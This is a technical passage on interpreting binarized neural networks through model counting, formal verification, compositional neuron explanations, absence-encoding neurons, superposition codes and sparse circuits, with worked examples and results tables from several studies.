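The most practical reason to avoid plain sampling is that some units rarely fire. Shih examined a region of 378 billion images around a handwritten 0, and the network classified only 0.005 per cent of them as 8. Sampling would need about 850 million passes to collect 46,000 of the images classified as 8, which would take about 14 minutes at a microsecond per pass. Shih's learner produced an exact diagram in 450 seconds. For a unit that fires on one input in 10¹², collecting as many firing inputs would take about 46 quadrillion passes.

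For a single unit over its immediate inputs, rare firing need not be a problem. In 2003, Martin Dyer published an approximation scheme for counting the solutions of the knapsack problem, which asks which sets of items stay within a weight limit. Counting the inputs on which a threshold function is 1 is the same problem, after replacing some inputs with their negations. The scheme combines sampling with a coarse version of the running-sum table:

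1. Round the weights so that the table has only about n³ cells, in a direction that keeps every firing input. The rounded unit then fires on at most n + 1 times as many inputs as the original.
2. Use the table to count the inputs on which the rounded unit fires, and to draw some of them at random.
3. Keep those on which the original unit also fires. The share kept, multiplied by the count from the table, estimates the true model count.

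The kept inputs are a uniform sample of the unit's models, so they can also be used to estimate its marginals. With 256 inputs, the table has about 17 million cells, and the program keeps at least one draw in 257 on average. Collecting 46,000 models therefore takes at most about 12 million draws on average, however rarely the unit fires. Sampling removes much of the need to compile a large single unit, unless one wants an exact answer.

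A unit in a later layer isn't generally a threshold function of the network's inputs, so the scheme doesn't apply there, but approximate model counting does. It adds random constraints to a formula until few models remain. Each constraint requires an odd (or an even) number of the variables in a random subset to be on, which removes about half of the remaining models. If n models remain after m constraints, the estimate is n × 2ᵐ.

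The three-input unit from the earlier sections has four models: A, B, A with B, and all three. Requiring exactly one of A and C to be on leaves two of them, and doubling that gives the correct count of 4. Requiring an odd number of A, B and C to be on instead leaves three, which gives an estimate of 6. The algorithm repeats the procedure with different constraints to make large errors unlikely.

Teodora Baluta and colleagues applied this method to binarized networks in 2019. They counted how many images within a certain number of pixel flips of a given image change the network's answer. According to Shi and colleagues, the method scaled to digit images of 10 × 10 pixels. The 960 test questions from Baluta's group became a benchmark.

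Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, made the method much faster. Earlier counters translated every unit into clauses with many auxiliary variables, so a network with a few hundred units could produce millions of clauses. Yang and colleagues gave the solver a direct way to handle the condition that a unit fires when enough of its inputs have the right value. They guaranteed each estimate to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with at least 80 per cent confidence, and allowed 5,000 seconds for each question:

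| Counter | Type of answer | Questions answered, out of 960 |
|---|---|---|
| Ganak, using clauses | exact | 424 |
| ApproxMC, using clauses | approximate | 770 |
| Yang and colleagues' counter | approximate | 868 |
| The same counter, also producing certificates | approximate | 832 |

The published scores imply that the last of these took about two minutes on average for each problem it solved, and that Ganak took about 25 minutes for each one it solved.

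A certificate records how many constraints the counter added and which models it then found. A separate, formally verified program checks these models. It also has the solver generate proofs that no other models satisfy the constraints, and a verified proof checker confirms those proofs, so nobody has to trust the solver. This process confirmed 827 of the 832 results within the time limit. The same procedure with clauses certified only 41 results, largely because each certificate had to record the values of all the auxiliary variables. While developing these certificates, Yang and colleagues found a bug in their solver.

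The guarantee is relative to the true count, so it is just as strong when one assignment in a trillion is a model as when half of them are. That makes it useful for estimating how rare something is, but a factor of 1.8 is far too loose for marginals. The marginal of an input can be estimated by counting the models with the input on and those with it off. If the two true counts are equal, the marginal is 1/2, but when each estimate can be off by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, the estimated marginal can be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.76. To limit the error to 0.01, each count would have to be within about 2 per cent of the true value, and the number of models the solver must list grows roughly with the inverse square of that tolerance.

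### What yes/no verifiers prove

Proving that a network never does something is often easier than counting how often it does. On the same 960 benchmark questions, Yang and colleagues' solver took at most 75 seconds to decide whether any image within the allowed distance changes the network's answer. It found that at least one image does in 835 of them. The solver's result would be the same for a network with one such image as for a network with billions, which is why Baluta's group wanted to count them.

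Verifiers for ordinary networks answer the same kind of question about real-valued inputs. Given a range of inputs and a forbidden output, they look for an input in the range that produces that output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* uses these verifiers to test circuits in the mechanistic sense, which are parts of the network itself. The method gives the same input to the full network and to a copy in which everything outside the circuit is held fixed. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance for every input in a region around some images.

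To find a circuit, a program removes one component after another, keeping each removal only if the test still succeeds. The study compares this with a faster version that tests the outputs only on sampled inputs:

| Images | Time, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 2,971 s |
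| GTSRB traffic signs | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet runway images | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 180 s |

All the verified circuits hold throughout the region, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. For MNIST, they average 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6. Most of the sampled circuits failed despite passing their own test, because a sample can easily miss the inputs where two functions differ most. These failures aren't evidence against sampled marginals, since a few exceptional inputs can refute a claim about every input but hardly change an average.

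The percentages in the table are shares of circuits, not of inputs. One counterexample is enough to fail a circuit, so the method doesn't measure the share of the region where a failed circuit disagrees with its network. To speed up the search, verifiers often replace the exact set of possible outputs with a larger set that is easier to compute. The proof is valid if the larger set contains no forbidden output, but the size of that set doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many inputs produce one.

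A SAT solver's yes/no answers can still be enough to determine which side of 1/2 a marginal is on. In a binary neural network, the solver can test whether a unit is positively unate in a pixel and depends on it. If both hold, the pixel's uniform marginal must be above 1/2, so no compiled circuit or model count is needed to show this.

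## Does a condition on inputs tell us which feature a unit represents?

Compiling a unit gives us the exact set of inputs that make it fire, but we may not be able to describe those inputs briefly, and they may not match a concept we have a name for. A circuit with thousands of edges describes a function completely but is too large for a person to read. Even a short rule may not express a familiar concept. For example, Shi and colleagues' classifier outputs "0" whenever three particular pixels are white, which isn't what people mean by a zero.

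A unit's name also depends on what its inputs stand for. The three-input unit from the earlier sections fires when at least two of these conditions hold: A is on, B is on, C is off. If A means fever, B means cough and C means vaccinated, the unit might track influenza. If A means a steady income, B means savings and C means debts, it might track creditworthiness. The circuit and the marginals are the same in both cases. Whether the unit tracks influenza depends on which patients have the disease, and model counting cannot provide that information.

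Marginals over pixels look more like a concept because we can display them as a picture. But a concept such as "a vertical line" covers lines in several places, and the picture blurs them together. The following three units read a patch of 3 × 3 pixels:

| The unit fires when | Models out of 512 | Marginal of every pixel |
|---|---|---|
| at least one column is fully lit | 169 | 0.645 |
| at least one row is fully lit | 169 | 0.645 |
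| at least five pixels are lit | 256 | 0.637 |

We would call these units detectors of vertical lines, horizontal lines and brightness, yet each unit's marginals are uniform across pixels and almost the same as the other units'. An exact overlap test would tell the units apart, since each concept has a simple formula over pixels. Nobody can write such a formula for "table" or "dog", so researchers who want to describe units with those words usually use labelled images.

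### Naming concepts from labelled images

A compositional explanation is a logical formula over human concepts, such as "(cat or car) and white", that matches the places where a neuron is active. Mu and Andreas introduced the method in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), extending earlier work that gave each neuron a single concept. It needs a set of images whose every pixel has been labelled with its concepts, either by people or by a program. The neuron is usually a convolution filter taken at all its positions, so its activations form a map that the search program can enlarge to the size of the image. The search program treats the highest activations, commonly the top 0.5 per cent, as firing and looks for the formula that overlaps most with them. It measures overlap by the same ratio of "both" to "either" as for compiled units, but counts labelled pixels in a collection of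 images instead of all possible inputs.

There are too many formulas to try one by one, so most programs use beam search. They score all single concepts, keep the best few, extend those by one concept, and repeat. This can miss the best formula. Suppose a neuron fires at two pixels, each labelled both "white" and "table". Each label also covers three pixels that the other doesn't, so each has an overlap of 2/5. A third label, "striped", covers one of the two pixels and nothing else, for an overlap of 1/2. A search that keeps only the best candidate continues from "striped" and never tries "white and table", which has an overlap of 1.

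*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents an algorithm that always finds the best formula of a given length, provided that each concept appears at most once and the formula adds one concept at a time with "or", "and" or "and not". It avoids most of the search by calculating limits on how many pixels a formula can cover. If two concepts cover 30 and 20 of the pixels where the neuron fires, then "one or the other" covers at least 30 and at most 50. Concepts can't overlap on pixels with only one label, so there the two counts can simply be added. From these limits the algorithm works out the highest overlap with the neuron's firing that any extension of a partial formula could reach. If another formula is already certain to do better, the algorithm drops the partial formula and all its extensions.

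For formulas of up to three concepts, chosen from 1,198 that often overlap, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron. Ordinary beam search took slightly longer, and faster versions of beam search took around two minutes. Trying every formula would have taken an estimated 400 million hours. La Rosa and Gilpin then checked how often beam search had found the best formula:

| Network | Neurons with a different best formula | Average overlap, beam search | Average overlap, best formula |
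|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The averages include only neurons for which the two formulas differ. In their conference slides, La Rosa and Gilpin add a fourth network, EfficientViT, with 26 per cent.

Beam search therefore often returns the wrong formula, but its overlap is nearly as high as that of the best formula. The more serious problem is that even the best overlaps are low, partly because of the threshold. If a neuron fires at 0.5 per cent of all pixels and a concept covers 5 per cent, their overlap can't exceed 0.1, even if the neuron fires only on that concept. Still, researchers in this field often treat a neuron with an overlap below 0.04 as uninterpretable, and the DenseNet161 averages are close to that line. A formula can therefore be guaranteed to fit at least as well as any other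 short formula and still describe the neuron poorly.

Some formulas also imply things that the images cannot test. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", which suggests that the neuron does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but the image collection contains none. The optimal search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit", which has the same overlap but limits the exception to flowers, where examples exist. A program could settle such a question by counting on a compiled unit, but only if someone could first express "ball pit" and "dining room" as conditions on the unit's inputs.

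### Neurons that respond to something missing

The "not" in such a formula shows only where a neuron is active, not whether adding the concept would make the neuron less active. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this causal effect. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an otherwise unchanged input lowers the neuron's activation. This requires only a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and something else that activates the neuron, such as a positive bias.

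To test image classifiers for this, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each neuron most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patch was either random, one that activated the neuron strongly, or one that activated it least. The average activations were:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Strongly activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
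| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Hesse and colleagues chose the last kind of patch for its low activation, so they could expect some drop. The test also showed that these patches suppress a neuron even when the rest of the image activates it strongly. Patches showing the concepts after "not" in compositional explanations did not have this effect. For the VGG19 neurons whose explanations included such a concept, the average was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random patches.

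The suppressing patches often came from similar classes. For example, a neuron that helped to recognise border collies was suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. Relying on a feature's absence can also bias a classifier. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. They then retrained it with a penalty for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. When they put patches beside malignant lesions instead, the retrained classifier recognised only 17 per cent of those lesions, because it still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising the use of the patch's absence as well raised this to 43 per cent.

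Marginals below 1/2 would reveal a unit of this kind if they are for its immediate inputs and the count is uniform, because an input with such a marginal must have a negative weight. If that input comes from a unit that detects dog snouts, the unit above encodes the absence of snouts. But we can only conclude this if we already know what the lower unit detects.

Over pixels, the connection is much weaker. Suppose a unit fires unless k particular pixels are all white. Each of these pixels then has a marginal of

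1/2 − 1/(2(2ᵏ − 1)).

This value is 0.43 for three pixels and 0.499 for nine, and for a stroke of 39 pixels it differs from 1/2 by about one part in a trillion. The grid would look blank, even though the unit's behaviour depends only on whether the stroke is absent.

A marginal below 1/2 does not always mean that the unit detects an absence, either. If white is coded as 1, a unit that detects a dark stroke has marginals below 1/2 along the stroke, even though it responds to the stroke's presence. Swapping the codes for black and white would turn every marginal m into 1 − m without changing what the unit detects.

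With a compiled unit, a program can instead run an exact version of the patch test by comparing the unit's overall firing rate with its rate when the pattern's pixels are fixed. For the nine-pixel pattern, the firing rate drops from 511/512 to 0. The test works for patterns of black and white pixels alike, but it detects only changes that cross the threshold. If a patch lowers a unit's sum from 2.98 to 0.94 and the threshold is 0, the unit fires before and after, so the firing rate doesn't change.

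### Pictures made from logical formulas

*Rule Extraction from Binary Neural Networks with Convolutional Rules for Model Validation* (Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues, 2020) also makes pictures of hidden units from logical descriptions. It approximates each filter in a binary neural network by a formula with up to k terms joined by "or", each of which joins several pixels or negated pixels with "and". The program starts from a random formula. At each step it picks a training example on which the formula and the filter disagree, and changes a term to reduce the error. Because the formula refers to pixels by their position within the filter, it applies wherever the filter moves.

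Each term becomes a small picture, with white for pixels that must be on, black for pixels that must be off, and grey for the rest. Formulas with few terms often highlighted a single pixel, which helped to separate the classes but was hard to interpret. Burkhardt and colleagues therefore used 150 terms and summed the pictures. On MNIST digits, with a filter as large as the image, the result looked almost like a prototype of the digit and was easier to recognise than the filter's weights.

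These pictures resemble grids of marginals, but they give every term equal weight, however many inputs it covers. Take the formula

x₁ or (x₂ and x₃ and x₄).

All four inputs would appear equally bright in the summed picture because each occurs once, but the marginal is 8/9 for x₁ and 5/9 for each of the others. The formulas also fit the filter's behaviour on digit images, so the pictures, unlike a plain grid of marginals, are not averages over noise.

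The experiment doesn't show that such pictures can identify an unknown feature. Burkhardt and colleagues knew what to look for because they had trained the network to recognise a particular digit, and smaller filters on MNIST gave no interpretable pictures. The researchers measured how well the formulas reproduced the network, but not how well people understood the formulas. With 40 terms, formulas built layer by layer agreed with the network more often than formulas fitted only to its inputs and final outputs, though only slightly more often on CIFAR-10. The researchers write that the network was not significantly more accurate than these formulas on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. But they report p-values of 0.00 for both comparisons, which would mean that the network was significantly more accurate.

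Fuxjaeger and Belle (2019), in *Logical Interpretations of Autoencoders*, came closer to the counting method by using a PSDD, an SDD with learned probabilities. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. They trained one with a code of 32 binary variables, then learned a PSDD over these variables and the image's label. A program can use the PSDD to calculate each label's exact probability for a given code.

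To see what a code variable captured, they drew some codes from the PSDD with the variable on and others with it off, decoded them into images, and subtracted one group's average image from the other's. This is similar to subtracting a pixel's marginal when a unit is off from its marginal when it fires, but the images come from the decoder, so they look like digits instead of noise. Some differences looked like slightly bent lines and others like round shapes.

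Such a picture can still mislead. If a variable is on mainly for zeros, the average difference may show a whole ring, even if the variable controls only part of it and the other variables control the rest. The PSDD also describes the code but not the encoder that produces it, so it doesn't show which images turn a variable on.

The code also lost information. Classification from the PSDD was 89.55 per cent accurate on MNIST, compared with 99.3 per cent for a convolutional network. It was 75 per cent accurate on Fashion-MNIST, but only 29 per cent on EMNIST, which has 47 classes of letters and digits. A longer code would keep more of the image, but Fuxjaeger and Belle found that the PSDD learning program handles large codes poorly.

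### Features spread over several units

So far we have considered whether each unit represents its own feature. A network may instead represent one feature with several units and use each unit for several features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Hinton and colleagues were already discussing such distributed representations in 1986. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use distributed representations to encode more features than they have units.

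*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) proposes a specific form of it for networks that compute Boolean expressions. Each feature has a code, a set of units that all perform the same computation. To compute "x₁ and x₂", every unit in the code receives both inputs and computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is positive only if both inputs are on. Different codes may share units, but not many.

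The consequences for counting are visible in a small example with step units. Suppose a network has six inputs and needs to detect three features: "x₁ and x₂", "x₃ and x₄", and "x₅ and x₆". It has three units, each of which fires when at least two of its inputs are on:

- P reads x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄.
- Q reads x₁, x₂, x₅ and x₆.
- R reads x₃, x₄, x₅ and x₆.

The code for "x₁ and x₂" consists of P and Q. Unit P fires on 11 of the 16 settings of its inputs, and each input has a marginal of 7/11. By Chow's theorem, no other function has this model count and these marginals. But P responds in the same way to every pair of its inputs, so even a complete description of P does not indicate that x₁ is paired with x₂ rather than x₃.

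Counting can still test whether a group of units represents a feature. The overlaps with "x₁ and x₂" are:

| What the network shows | Over all 64 inputs | Over inputs with at most two on |
|---|---|---|
| P fires | 16/44 | 1/6 |
| P and Q both fire | 16/35 | 1 |

If at most two inputs are on, P and Q together identify the feature perfectly. With more inputs on, the codes interfere with one another. For example, turning on x₁, x₃ and x₅ makes all three units fire even though no pair is complete. A uniform count weights such inputs the same as sparse ones, so it makes the code look poor even if the network only receives sparse inputs.

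A program can join the circuits of P and Q with "and" and count the models of the result. It is hard to know which units to join, because a layer of 1,000 units has about 41 billion groups of four. Adler and colleagues find the groups from the signs of the weights. In the example, x₁ and x₂ both have positive weights into P and Q and none into R, and no other input has this pattern. Their marginals follow the same pattern, at 7/11 for P and Q and 1/2 for R, but anyone who has the weights can see it without counting models.

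Adler and colleagues found codes of this kind in networks trained by gradient descent, and fully decoded several of them. They also found that accuracy broke down when a network had to compute more features than it had room to encode. Most of the networks had a single hidden layer and learned Boolean formulas, so the results don't show how often larger networks use the same scheme.

### What a learned feature would need before counting

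In large networks, researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A typical feature has the value

ReLU(w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b),

where z₁ to zₙ are the activations of the layer's units. If these are all 0 or 1, then "the feature is active" is a threshold function of them, and a program could compile it like any other unit. In an ordinary network they are real numbers, so several further steps would be necessary.

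One way to make a feature binary is to choose a threshold above which it counts as on. This discards the feature's strength, which the network may also use. To find out whether that matters, one could replace every active value with the feature's average active value and measure how much the network's predictions change. Training a discrete code from the start, as Fuxjaeger and Belle did, avoids rounding it afterwards.

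The inputs have to be binary too, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Numbering the tokens and writing each number in 16 bits would take 160 inputs, but the marginal of a single bit would mean nothing to a reader. Giving every token its own input at every position would make the marginals meaningful, but it would require 500,000 inputs and a constraint that exactly one token occupies each position.

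Everything between the tokens and the feature would also need a Boolean form, and the count would be exact only for that rounded network. The choice of feature would still be uncertain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists feature splitting as a known problem of sparse autoencoders, along with features that change when training starts from different random numbers. Exact marginals would therefore describe only the version of a feature found in one training run.

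### Sparse circuits read by hand

Researchers can also train the network itself so that its features are easier to isolate. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, on computer code while forcing almost all weights to be zero. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could perform a simple task, holding everything outside that part at its average value. Some of these parts, which mechanistic interpretability researchers call circuits, were small enough to analyze by hand.

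One task was to close a quotation with the matching mark, single or double. In the circuit for this task, one neuron responds to both kinds of quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

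Counting could describe parts of this circuit. One bit can record whether a token is a quotation mark, and two bits, one for each sign, could represent the second neuron. Because most weights are zero, a neuron may depend on so few values that its truth table stays short once those values are binary.

The attention head is harder to convert because it computes a weighted average over positions, with weights that depend on the text. In another circuit, which closes one or two brackets at the end of a nested list, an attention head averages a signal from the opening brackets to estimate how deeply the list is nested. This average weakens as the text gets longer, and the researchers correctly predicted that a long list would make the network close too few brackets. Recording only whether each neuron is on would lose the average, which explains this error. A compiler would have to track a rounded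 average at every step, much as it tracks running sums for a single unit, and the compiled circuit could become far larger.

The inputs would also need a different distribution. Almost no random sequence of tokens is a program with a quotation to finish or a list to close, so we would learn very little about either task from uniform marginals. An exact count on the small circuit would apply to a simplified network, in which everything outside the circuit stays at its average value. That network may differ from the full one on other texts.
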